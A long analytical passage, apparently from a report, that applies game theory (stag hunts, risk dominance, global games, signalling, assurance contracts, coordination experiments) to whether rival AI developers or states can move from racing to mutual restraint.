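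Developers that race only because they fear a rival will race behave just like developers that would race anyway, so an outsider cannot distinguish them just by watching a race. Telling them apart requires evidence about what a developer would do if it believed its rival would hold back.

### When several developers must all hold back

With more than two developers, trust in each rival may not add up to enough trust in all of them. Suppose there are n firms and holding back is the better choice only if every rival holds back too. If a firm trusts each rival with probability t, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is t multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Restraint is then the better choice if

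t^(n − 1) ≥ p*

If p* = 0.79, each of five firms must be at least 94 percent confident in every rival (t ≥ 0.79^(1/4) ≈ 0.94). With three firms the threshold is about 89 percent, and with ten it is about 97 percent. Even at p* = 0.31, each of five firms needs about 75 percent confidence in every rival. These figures use the required confidence, p*, from a two-player game. In a real race with five firms, the payoffs would also change because each firm would have a smaller chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues left games with more players to future work, but expected that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

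The calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a single racing firm makes restraint the worse choice for all the others. If restraint were still the better choice with one of the four rivals racing, a firm would need to be only about 78 percent confident that each rival will hold back, instead of 94 percent. An agreement can therefore survive a distant laggard that ignores it, provided the other firms are still better off holding back while it races.

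The second assumption is that rivals choose independently. If all four would respond to the same news in the same way, a firm that was 79 percent sure that one would show restraint would be 79 percent sure that all would. AI firms face many of the same pressures, such as a regulator's decision or a competitor's new model, so their choices are probably linked. This link helps when the shared pressure favors restraint, but it can also make all the firms race at once.

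### Should rational players choose the better equilibrium?

Game theorists have tried to find a general rule for which of several equilibria rational players will choose. They need one because, as *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains, the usual argument for Nash equilibrium starts from a theory that recommends one strategy to each player, but doesn't show which strategy to recommend when a game has several equilibria.

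Harsanyi and Selten proposed such a rule in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. It ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance, so two developers who followed it in a stag hunt would always choose mutual restraint. In the worked example, they would hold back once C reached 1.59, even though just above that point the confidence each needs that the other will hold back is still close to 1.

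One defense of this ranking uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and since both know this, they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, replied that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the theory is supposed to explain what each would do alone. They added that Harsanyi and Selten knew this justification was questionable.

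Van Damme and Carlsson described a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting and both declining are equilibria, and both accepting pays more. But you lose nothing by declining, so accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 percent sure the other person will accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

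Risk dominance was the second standard in the 1988 theory, and it rests on a different thought process. Applied to the two states at C = 2, it goes as follows:

1. Both states know that the outcome will be either mutual restraint or mutual racing, but not which.
2. An outside observer assumes that each state has some belief about its rival's restraint, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be that belief.
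3. A state holds back only if its belief is above 0.79, so the observer predicts restraint with probability 0.21.
4. Each state takes the observer's prediction as its own starting belief about the rival. Since 0.21 is below 0.79, both race.

At C = 4, the observer would predict restraint with probability 0.69, above the required 0.31, so both sides would hold back. The outcome switches between racing and restraint when the required confidence is one half, so the simpler test, which assumes a rival is equally likely to race or hold back, gives the same answer.

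Harsanyi later reversed the ranking, putting risk dominance ahead of payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses those measures to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and takes the most probable one as the solution. The reversal matters in the worked example between C = 1.59 and C = 2.92, where payoff dominance favors restraint and risk dominance favors racing. Above 2.92, both favor restraint.

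Either version assumes that the players reason in the same way and know that they do. A few developers with similar training and access to the same research might come close to this. Rival governments seem much less likely to, since they may not even agree on the payoffs. Payoff dominance requires the most trust, because near the lower threshold it selects restraint even though a small chance of being wrong about its rival would make racing the better choice for a state.

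### Learning from past play

A second approach does not rely on this kind of reasoning. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) models a coordination game played many times by different people. Each knows only part of what others did in the past, chooses the best reply to that record and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically spend almost all their time in one equilibrium over the long run, which Young called stochastically stable. In games with two players and two options, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar result the same year.

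Mutual racing stays stable even when mutual restraint pays more because some equilibria take more mistakes to upset than others. In a simplified example, two developers each look at the other's last ten moves and treat the share in which it held back as the chance that it will hold back in the next round. At C = 2, where p* is 0.79, a developer holds back only if its rival held back in at least eight of the ten.

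Suppose both developers have always held back, and one then races by mistake three times in a row. It has now held back in only seven of the last ten rounds, so the other starts racing in reply. After three rounds of this, the first developer has reason to race as well, and both keep racing. If both had always raced instead, one would have to hold back by mistake eight times before the other held back even once in reply. If each mistake has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of three particular mistakes is one in a million, while that of eight is one in 10 quadrillion. Over a long enough period, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time racing.

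At C = 4 the advantage shifts to restraint. A developer now holds back if its rival did so in at least four of the last ten rounds, so four mistaken pauses in a row can set off lasting restraint. Ending restraint takes at least seven mistaken moves.

These models may take a very long time to reach their long-run outcome. *Coalitional stochastic stability*, a 2008 paper on coordinated mistakes, cites work by Glenn Ellison showing that random errors can take an extremely long time to move players between equilibria, although the move is faster if it can happen in a series of small steps. In the example at C = 2, a developer has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of making three or more mistakes in a given ten rounds. If a round is a major model release, a race to AGI would almost certainly end before such mistakes determined the outcome.

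The result also depends on how players err and learn. The same paper cites a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any stable outcome can prevail in the long run, given the right error rates. For example, if players paused by mistake much more often than they raced by mistake, restraint could prevail even at C = 2. Players who copy whoever did best, instead of choosing a best reply, may also end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

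AI developers fit these models poorly because they are few, think about the future, and can hold back on purpose to influence a rival. A developer that did this at C = 2 would lose 0.19 in each round until its rival responded, but it might accept the loss if it expected many later rounds of mutual restraint. The models are more useful for understanding the short run, in which developers who judge their rivals by past conduct will tend to stay in whichever equilibrium they are already in. After years of racing, such developers would tend to expect more racing and keep racing themselves.

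### Slight doubts about the danger

A third approach keeps the players rational but makes them slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. For games with two players and two options, van Damme and Carlsson proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that as the errors shrink toward zero, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when they are almost certain that they are in a stag hunt.

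The argument rules out choices one step at a time. Suppose the two equal states from the worked example each make a private estimate of C, and each thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

1. A state whose estimate is below 1.59 races, because racing is then better whatever the rival does.
2. A state whose estimate is exactly 1.59 or slightly higher would hold back only if it were almost sure of its rival. But there is about a 50 percent chance that the rival's estimate is lower, in which case the rival will race. So this state races too.
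3. Both states can work this out, which raises the level below which each expects the other to race. A state with an estimate slightly above the new level is in the same position as the one before it, and it also races.
4. The process continues upward until 50 percent confidence is enough for restraint, which happens at C = 2.92.

The same argument applies downward from 8.86, above which a state holds back whatever its rival does. A state with an estimate slightly below 8.86 needs very little confidence that its rival will hold back, and there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is higher, so it holds back too. Repeating this step extends restraint down to 2.92, where the two chains of reasoning meet. A state therefore races if its estimate is below 2.92 and holds back if it is above.

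At C = 2, both states may know C almost exactly and know that mutual restraint would be better for both. But each worries that the other may worry, and so on, until the chain reaches a state that would race regardless. They lack common knowledge of the danger, which would require each to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. More accurate estimates don't help in the version of the model that van Damme and Carlsson applied to stag hunts, because the switching point is the same however small the errors are.

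Required confidence is closely related to p-dominance. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024), an equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player thinks the others will play their part with at least probability p. At C = 2, mutual restraint is 0.79-dominant and mutual racing is 0.21-dominant. Shin, Rob and Morris proved in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (1995) that when players lack common knowledge, an equilibrium is the only one left if its p is below a number they called the belief potential. The belief potential is a property of the players' information, not their payoffs.

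Some of the assumptions of global games theory suit AI developers. Each has private test results and its own view of the danger, and each has reason to wonder how seriously its rivals take it. But the theory requires very long chains of reasoning. Yildiz's *Global Games* (2010) lists bank runs and currency attacks among the common applications, and in these, large numbers of people must guess what the rest will do. A small group of AI developers can ask one another, or respond to a public signal that all of them see.

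The argument also needs both a lower and an upper threshold, but the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Conitzer with non-additive risks have no upper threshold. In those models, private doubt can still rule out restraint through the upward chain when the required confidence is above one half, but there is no downward chain through which it could rule out racing and produce restraint when the required confidence is below one half.

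The theories stop agreeing when there are more than two players. Carlsson and van Damme compared their result with three others: Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, a 1990 rule by Werner Güth that ignores the number of players, and a rule by Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen that treats each rival as equally likely to hold back or race. The table applies their formulas to five firms that must all hold back for restraint to succeed. The last column uses the payoffs from the two-state model, so it shows only how far apart the theories are.

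| Theory | Restraint wins if required confidence is below | C at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Güth | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.28 | 4.3 |
| Global games | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | 0.06 | 7.2 |

The global-games figure comes from treating every possible number of restrained rivals, from none to four, as equally likely, which gives a one in five chance that all four hold back. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and options. They found that one outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors.

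The effect of doubt also depends on its source. In another version of the game by van Damme and Carlsson, each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the chance that none of the others meets one is high enough, which is the condition t^(n − 1) ≥ p* above. Five firms with p* = 0.79 could therefore tolerate almost a 6 percent chance of defection by each rival, but in the global game even a tiny error in the estimates rules out restraint at the same p*.

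Private estimates of a common danger set off a chain of doubts among the hunters, but their separate temptations don't. AI developers probably have both kinds of doubt about a rival. It might race because it is running out of money, which has little to do with anyone else, or because it has read the same evidence about the danger and found it less alarming. Carlsson and van Damme thought the choice between the two versions of the model had to depend on the situation.

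### The safer choice in repeated play

Restraint can also be an equilibrium without being safe in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threat to race forever after a betrayal can sustain restraint once δ, the weight on the next round, reaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5, however, cooperating is as good as racing only if a player is certain that the other will cooperate until betrayed. Cooperating and racing both earn a total of 6 against such a player, but against one that always races, cooperating earns 1 and racing earns 2.

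At δ = 0.6 the totals are R = 7.5, T = 6.5, P = 2.5 and S = 1.5. Either kind of wrong guess now costs 1, so required confidence falls to one half. In general, conditional cooperation is risk-dominant against constant racing when

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

Unlike the usual condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the risk-dominance condition includes S, the payoff to a player who keeps an agreement when the other breaks it. If S fell from 0 to −3, the usual threshold would stay at 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. The usual condition omits S because it only compares keeping an agreement with breaking it.

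In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski argued that this omission makes cooperation look easier than it is. They found that for a significant share of payoffs and discount factors, cooperative equilibria exist but are all risk-dominated. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels then derived a critical value of δ from a set of axioms. This value is always higher than the usual one, and it predicted behavior well in an experiment.

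For AI, S may be very low, since a developer that holds back while its rival races could lose for good. Even with S at 0, racing is still the safer choice in the earlier example, where a 40 percent chance of a final victory before the next round gave a δ of 0.57. That δ is high enough to sustain restraint but misses the stricter threshold, because the required confidence is 0.61. Restraint becomes the safer choice only if the chance of a final victory falls below about 37 percent.

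## How shared beliefs can move both sides to restraint

Two racing developers can move to mutual restraint without any change in their technology or payoffs if each comes to believe that the danger is large enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint, that its rival sees the danger too, and that its rival will hold back. The second belief matters because a rival that sees little danger will race. The third doesn't follow from the first two, since a rival that takes the danger seriously may still race for fear that the other developer will. Roussel and colleagues treated the danger as an objective quantity and left each state's beliefs about it to future work, but the payoffs in their model are enough to work out when each belief matters.

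### Private warnings and public ones

If two equal states in that model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both believe that C, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1, each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Each state then learns privately, from its own tests, that C is really 2, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival has learned this too. When C is 2, a state holds back only if it is at least 79 percent confident that its rival will. A rival that still believes C is 1 will race, so neither state can be more than 70 percent confident of the other's restraint. Both therefore race, even though both know that C is 2 and would prefer the payoff of 0.50 from mutual restraint to the 0.13 from mutual racing.

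If both states hear the same evidence in a joint briefing, where each sees the other hear it, the danger becomes common knowledge and the 70 percent ceiling on confidence no longer applies. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one because the briefing doesn't determine what either state will do. At C = 4, the private warning could have been enough, since restraint requires only 31 percent confidence.

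Privately telling each other what they know can fail to get the states the same result. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why in 1989, using a puzzle called the electronic mail game. In a version adapted to the two states, C is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and only the first state finds out which. If C is 2, the first state's computer automatically emails the second state's computer, which automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each state sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

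1. If C is 1, the first state sends nothing and races.
2. If the second state receives nothing, it thinks there is a 91 percent chance that C is 1, so it races.
3. If the first state sends an email and gets no confirmation, either the email or the confirmation got lost. There is a 53 percent chance that it was the email, in which case the second state is racing. The first state can therefore be at most 47 percent confident of its rival's restraint. It needs 79 percent, so it races too.
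4. If the second state has confirmed and hears nothing more, it is in the same position and also races. The same step then applies after any number of messages.

Both states race even after 20 emails have arrived. Each knows that C is 2 and that the other knows it, but the danger is still not common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the original argument, which starts from the same case of a player who has received no message. The result holds only if the required confidence is above about one half. At C = 4, 47 percent confidence is more than enough, so one email could bring about restraint.

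The problem is no easier with more players. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when several players meet publicly but never all together. Five AI firms that meet only in twos and threes might therefore achieve less than they would in a single meeting of all five.

Few people reason through 20 levels of what others know. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) proved a similar result for two states that are slightly unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. They suggested treating the long chains of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how trustworthy their counterparts are and how those counterparts see them. They thought the model suited the origins of the First World War, when states were unsure whether military technology favored the attacker. They thought it suited the Second World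 War less well, because one side wanted to overturn the existing order.

A signal is public here only if its recipients can see that the others have received it too. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe explained public ceremonies and advertising during the most widely watched television broadcasts as ways of creating common knowledge among people who want to do what others do. By the same reasoning, an AI company does more for coordination by presenting its safety findings to all its competitors together than by sending them to each one in confidence.

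Public signals can also do harm. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that people who want to match each other's choices give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it is also evidence of what everyone else will think. If a prominent report wrongly described advanced AI as fairly safe, a developer with good private evidence that it was dangerous might still race, because it would expect its rivals to act on the report.

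### Why a promise of restraint proves little

Even when both sides know the danger, a promise to hold back may contain no information, an objection Robert Aumann raised in 1990. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explained it in *Cheap Talk* with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever she planned to do, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise.

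The objection applies whenever T exceeds P, that is, whenever a player who races is better off if its rival holds back. The worked payoffs meet this condition at every level of danger. At C = 2, a racing state gets 0.45 if its rival holds back and 0.13 if it doesn't. At C = 4, the payoffs are 0.20 and −0.18. The benefit of deceiving the rival grows slightly with the danger because a second racing state makes a catastrophe more likely. In Conitzer's model, when a second project adds no risk, T equals P and a player who means to race gains nothing by lying.

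Farrell and Rabin distinguished two properties that make a promise credible. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property. In a stag hunt it is self-committing, because if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signaling, and Aumann thought this alone made the promise worthless.

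Farrell and Rabin saw the force of the argument that a promise to hunt stag isn't self-signaling, but they suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. A player with stag hunt payoffs breaks a promise only if she expects the other to doubt it, so talk can work if the two start by taking each other at their word, as people usually do. Farrell and Rabin compared this to two firms that would both profit from cutting output. Each firm wants the other to cut back regardless of its own plans, so an invitation to collude isn't self-signaling either. Yet antitrust law forbids competitors from discussing prices in this way, and Farrell and Rabin thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the ban.

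In formal models, whether talk can produce cooperation depends on what the players are unsure about. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, each state has slightly different private evidence about the same danger. When T exceeds P and the required confidence is above one half, as it is at C = 2, both states still race even if one can send a message from a finite list of any length. If both can send messages but each has only two to choose from, Acharya and Ramsay proved that talk fails when the required confidence is above seven eighths. In the worked payoffs, this result covers only values of C from 1.59 to about 1.81. They also gave an example with T below P in which a message from one state is enough to produce cooperation.

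*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) reaches a more hopeful result for players with independent private reasons to race. Racing lowers each player's payoff by an amount only that player knows. In an example using the paper's formulas, this amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a player who races against a restrained rival gains 0.06, and a player who holds back against a racing rival loses 11. Fewer than 1 percent of players lose so little by racing that they always race. But players who lose slightly more race for fear of meeting one of them, which gives players who lose still more a reason to be afraid, and the fear spreads until everyone races.

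If both players can announce "hawk" or "dove" before they choose, Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the 80 percent with the highest costs say "dove" and hold back if the other player says it too. The 17 percent with the lowest costs also say "dove," but they race. The 3 percent in the middle say "hawk." They care most about matching the other player's choice, and saying "hawk" makes the outcome certain, because two players who both say it hold back, and if only one says it, both race. Since this middle group identifies itself, fear no longer spreads through it from the aggressive players to the peaceful ones. A peaceful player who hears "dove" knows the other player is either peaceful or aggressive, and aggressive players are rare enough that holding back is worth the risk. The chance of mutual restraint rises from zero to about 64 percent.

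AI developers seem unlikely to announce aggressive plans in order to appear moderate, so the example is more useful for showing whether talk can convey information than for predicting how negotiators would use it. The equilibrium in the example also depends on committed racers being rare. It no longer exists if the gain from racing alone rises from 0.06 to 1, so that a tenth of players always race.

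### Signals that only a trustworthy player would send

When a rival may be untrustworthy, its actions can be more convincing than its promises if a player who meant to race would be unwilling to take the same actions. Kydd (2000) found that players can reassure each other this way if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's model with simple numbers. A trustworthy player has stag hunt payoffs (R = 2, T = 1, P = 0, S = −1). An untrustworthy player has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with R and T swapped. They play two rounds, and the first-round payoffs are α times those in the second. If each player is trustworthy with probability 25 percent, a trustworthy player would race in a single round, because it needs 50 percent confidence that the other is trustworthy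 before it will show restraint.

For the first round to serve as a signal, trustworthy players must hold back in it and untrustworthy ones must race. Two players who have both held back then cooperate in the second round, and any other pair races. The calculation for each type is short:

- A trustworthy player who holds back gets 2α + 2 if the other is trustworthy and −α if not, which averages 0.5 − 0.25α. Racing averages 0.25α. Holding back is at least as good if α is 1 or less.
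- An untrustworthy player who races averages 0.5α. If it pretends to be trustworthy and then betrays the other player in the second round, it averages 0.5 − 0.5α. Racing at once is at least as good if α is 0.5 or more.

The signal therefore works when the first round is worth between half as much as the second and the same amount. If it is worth less, untrustworthy players pretend to be trustworthy, and if it is worth more, trustworthy players won't risk holding back. With these payoffs and an initial trust t below one half, the first round must be worth between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as much as the second. This range always exists, as Kydd argued, but at 10 percent trust it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so a player who slightly misjudged the other's distrust would miss it. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, trustworthy pairs cooperated less often than the theory predicts.

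In the model of Roussel and colleagues, which has two equal states, the signal works over a wider range of values for the first round relative to the second. Suppose a trustworthy state believes that C is 4, an untrustworthy one believes that C is 1, and each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. The signal then works if the first round is worth between about 0.3 and 2.9 times as much as the second.

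A bigger problem for AI is the size of the final prize. If the last stage of the race decides who controls superintelligence, almost anything a developer gives up beforehand is small in comparison, so one that plans to race at the end can accept those losses to appear trustworthy until then. Postponing a product launch would be far too small a sacrifice to show that a developer is trustworthy. Giving a rival time to catch up would be more convincing, but it is also the step a trustworthy developer would be most afraid to take.

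#### The end of the Cold War

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. That year he halted Soviet nuclear tests, a fairly minor concession that was easy to reverse, and the United States went on testing. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear weapons and required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet Union then withdrew from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to its conventional forces in Europe.

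In the model's terms, a hostile government could also have taken the early steps without giving up much. The troop cuts were different, because a government that planned to threaten Western Europe would have given up its main means of doing so. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* proposes a similar sequence as a remedy, with step-by-step agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. It also warns that distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss cooperative signals altogether.

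Other scholars doubt that the case is mainly about signals and trust. Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions, argue that cooperative gestures are nearly always either too safe to prove anything or too dangerous to make. The chapter *The End of the Cold War* reexamines these Soviet moves to see whether American and Soviet leaders came to trust each other or stayed uncertain. The INF Treaty also included on-site inspections, and in *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine examined whether trust or inspections made the treaty possible. If the inspections were good enough, the United States could have signed without trusting the Soviet Union.

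According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Soviet Union used the idea of "strategic stability" in the arms talks to try to constrain the Reagan administration's nuclear buildup, so not every Soviet proposal for restraint was a reassurance. We would expect this from Aumann's argument, since a competitor also benefits from its rival's restraint.

The most damaging objection is that even a hostile Soviet government might have cut its army if it could no longer afford it, and the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. The cuts would then reflect a change in Soviet payoffs and be only weak evidence of Soviet intentions. *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (Lebow, 1999) argues more broadly that focusing almost exclusively on Gorbachev's policies frames the puzzle too narrowly, because the conflict was already changing before them. The history fits Kydd's account well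 enough, but trust, inspections and the economy all changed within a few years, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

### Moving first

A state can also hold back first, where its rival can see it, so the rival doesn't have to guess. At C = 2, a state that sees an equal rival hold back gets 0.50 by doing the same and 0.45 by racing, so it holds back. If it sees the rival race, it races too. The state that moves first therefore gets 0.50 by holding back and 0.13 by racing, so it holds back.

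The first state may not be sure that its rival will respond in this way. Let u be the probability that the rival matches its restraint. Holding back gives uR + (1 − u)S on average. Racing gives only P, because the rival will see it and race as well. Holding back is better if

u ≥ (P − S)/(R − S)

At C = 2 this is 33 percent, compared with the 79 percent a state needs when both choose at the same time. At C = 4 it is 16 percent, compared with 31 percent. The figures are lower because a state whose rival can see it racing can no longer hope to race while the rival holds back.

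Showing restraint first fails if the danger is below the lower threshold. At C = 1, the rival replies to restraint by racing, and the first state gets 0.06 instead of the 0.28 it would get from mutual racing. An untrustworthy rival, one that sees less danger or cares less about it, also replies by racing at any C.

If one state is ahead, the order of moves matters. With a capability gap of 0.05 and C = 2, the laggard would answer the leader's restraint by racing, because C is below the laggard's lower threshold of 2.22. The leader's lower threshold is about 0.96, so the leader would follow if the laggard held back first. The laggard would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 0.38 to it, to mutual racing, which is worth 0.02. But once the leader had stopped, the laggard would gain by racing again, so holding back first helps only if the laggard can't easily reverse that move.

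Making a visible first move toward restraint is difficult with AI, and the move is worth less the longer a breach can stay hidden. A state can dismantle a missile in front of inspectors, but a developer that has paused a training run can resume it, perhaps in a building its rival doesn't know about. If the rival can't tell whether the pause is real, the two are in effect choosing at the same time again, and the higher figures apply.

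### Pledges that take effect together

Someone still has to hold back first, and doing so is riskier with several rivals. A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, avoids this problem. Each developer promises to hold back if enough others make the same promise, and the pledge binds nobody until they do.

In the earlier example with five firms, restraint is better than racing only if all five hold back, and each firm had to be 94 percent sure that each rival would do so. Suppose the firms can sign a pledge that a regulator will enforce, but only once all five have signed. If any other firm refuses, a firm that has signed is free to race and gets P, as it would have without signing. If all the others sign, its signature raises its payoff from P to R. Signing can't make a firm worse off, so it doesn't need to be confident that its rivals will sign. All five refusing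 is still an equilibrium, because a lone signature changes nothing, but no firm gains by refusing.

An enforced pledge works even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it needs only R to exceed P. If nobody enforces the pledge, the firms are back in the original game once all five have signed. The pledge can then hold only above the lower threshold, and only if each firm expects the others to comply. A public list of five signatures gives them some reason to expect that. But Aumann's objection applies here too. A firm that intends to race also has good reason to sign, since signing doesn't bind it and may persuade its four rivals to stop.

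Requiring everyone to join gives each participant a veto. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. It has never entered into force because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A lower requirement, such as four firms out of five, would stop one firm from blocking the rest. But even if the four are still better off with restraint while the fifth races, a firm that expects the others to sign without it may stay out if it would gain more by racing than by joining them.

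The content of a pledge matters as much as the number of signatures. Rivals might be able to check a promise not to train models above a certain size by looking at power use or chip purchases, but a firm could break a promise to develop AI responsibly without anyone being sure that it had.

### How belief can collapse back to racing

Mutual restraint can break down over a false alarm, most easily when C is just above the lower threshold. Suppose a state at C = 2 is 90 percent sure that its rival is holding back, and satellite images then show heavy power use at one of the rival's data centers. Such images would turn up 60 percent of the time if the rival were racing and 20 percent if it were not. The state's confidence falls to 75 percent, below the 79 percent it needs, and it starts racing. The rival may have been holding back, but once it sees the state racing, it has reason to race too.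 At C = 4, it would take three such independent observations to bring confidence below the required 31 percent.

Third parties can deliberately trigger a collapse of restraint. Baliga and Sjöström added a provocateur to their model, a hard-liner on one side who wants that side to race and the other to hold back. If the gain from racing alone is 1, the loss from holding back against a racing rival is 11, and each player's private cost of racing lies anywhere between 0 and 20, then without the provocateur each player races with a probability of 10 percent, half of it due to fear that the other will race. The provocateur knows the home side's leader well and makes a hostile public statement only when it will tip that leader into racing. The rival understands this, concludes from the statement that its opponent will race, and races with a probability of 55 percent.

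Everyone in the model knows what the provocateur wants, but neither side can ignore the statement, because each expects the other to react to it. Even silence does some harm, because it may mean that the leader was going to race anyway and needed no encouragement. The rival's probability of racing is therefore 12 percent instead of 10. Baliga and Sjöström's real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. In an AI race, an executive or politician who publicly vowed to win at any cost could have a similar effect, even if nobody thought that person spoke for the rest of the company or government.

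Better monitoring would prevent some false alarms, but it can also remove uncertainty that deters attacks. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a small country may or may not have acquired weapons of mass destruction. A fearful major power will attack the country if it is armed, a greedy one will attack if it is unarmed, and the country doesn't know which kind it faces. If the country hides whether it is armed, the doubt can deter both kinds. If inspectors reveal the truth, one kind or the other will attack. A developer might fear sabotage if its AI program is strong and domination by a rival if the program is weak. It would then have a similar reason to refuse inspections, even if it was keeping its promise to hold back.

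## Laboratory experiments on coordination with people

Theories of equilibrium selection disagree about what players do when mutual restraint has the higher payoff but racing is safer. Economists began testing this with people around 1990. In the experiments below, "stag" corresponds to restraint and "hare" to racing. The participants are usually students who play for small sums against partners they can't identify. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, anyone can calculate exactly how confident a player must be that the partner will choose stag for stag to be the better choice, which is impossible for real AI developers.

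### How players end up in the worse equilibrium

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports one of the best-known early results, from a stag hunt with many players. Each member of a group chooses how much effort to make and pays for it, but the benefit depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. Everyone does best if all choose the highest effort, but if one person chooses less, the others' extra effort is wasted. Small groups that stayed together reached the best outcome, while large groups quickly fell to the lowest effort.

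As in the earlier example with five AI firms, much of the difference comes from the number of people each player has to trust. If an extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents when everyone else makes it too, it is worth making only if a player is at least 50 percent sure that all the others will. In a pair, the player needs to be 50 percent sure of one partner, but in a group of 15 whose members decide independently, the player needs to be about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results on Coordination* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another, and notes that the traditional ways of ruling out equilibria don't explain it.

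Pairs can also fail to hunt stag together, especially if partners keep changing. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had participants play 22 rounds of a stag hunt with changing partners, so that each met every other player twice. Players earned 1,000 points each for hunting stag together, 800 for hunting hare whatever the partner did, and nothing for hunting stag alone, so the required confidence that the partner would hunt stag was 80 percent. When players couldn't send messages, about 10 percent of pairs hunted stag together in the first 11 rounds, and none did in the last 11.

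#### The cost of a wrong guess

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether the size of the loss from a wrong guess affects how people play. They compared three stag hunts, each with a required confidence of 80 percent. In each, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with partners changing at random. The table scales the payoffs so that hunting stag together pays 45 and hunting stag alone pays nothing. The results are from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled the data from eight stag hunt experiments.

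| Hare pays, if partner hunts stag | Hare pays, if partner hunts hare | Cost of wrongly choosing hare | Cost of wrongly choosing stag | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 31% |

The 71 percent also includes people who played the same game in a later experiment. People chose stag much less often when a wrong guess cost more, even though all three games required the same confidence that the other player would choose stag. Battalio and colleagues concluded that stronger incentives to choose well drive players toward the risk-dominant equilibrium.

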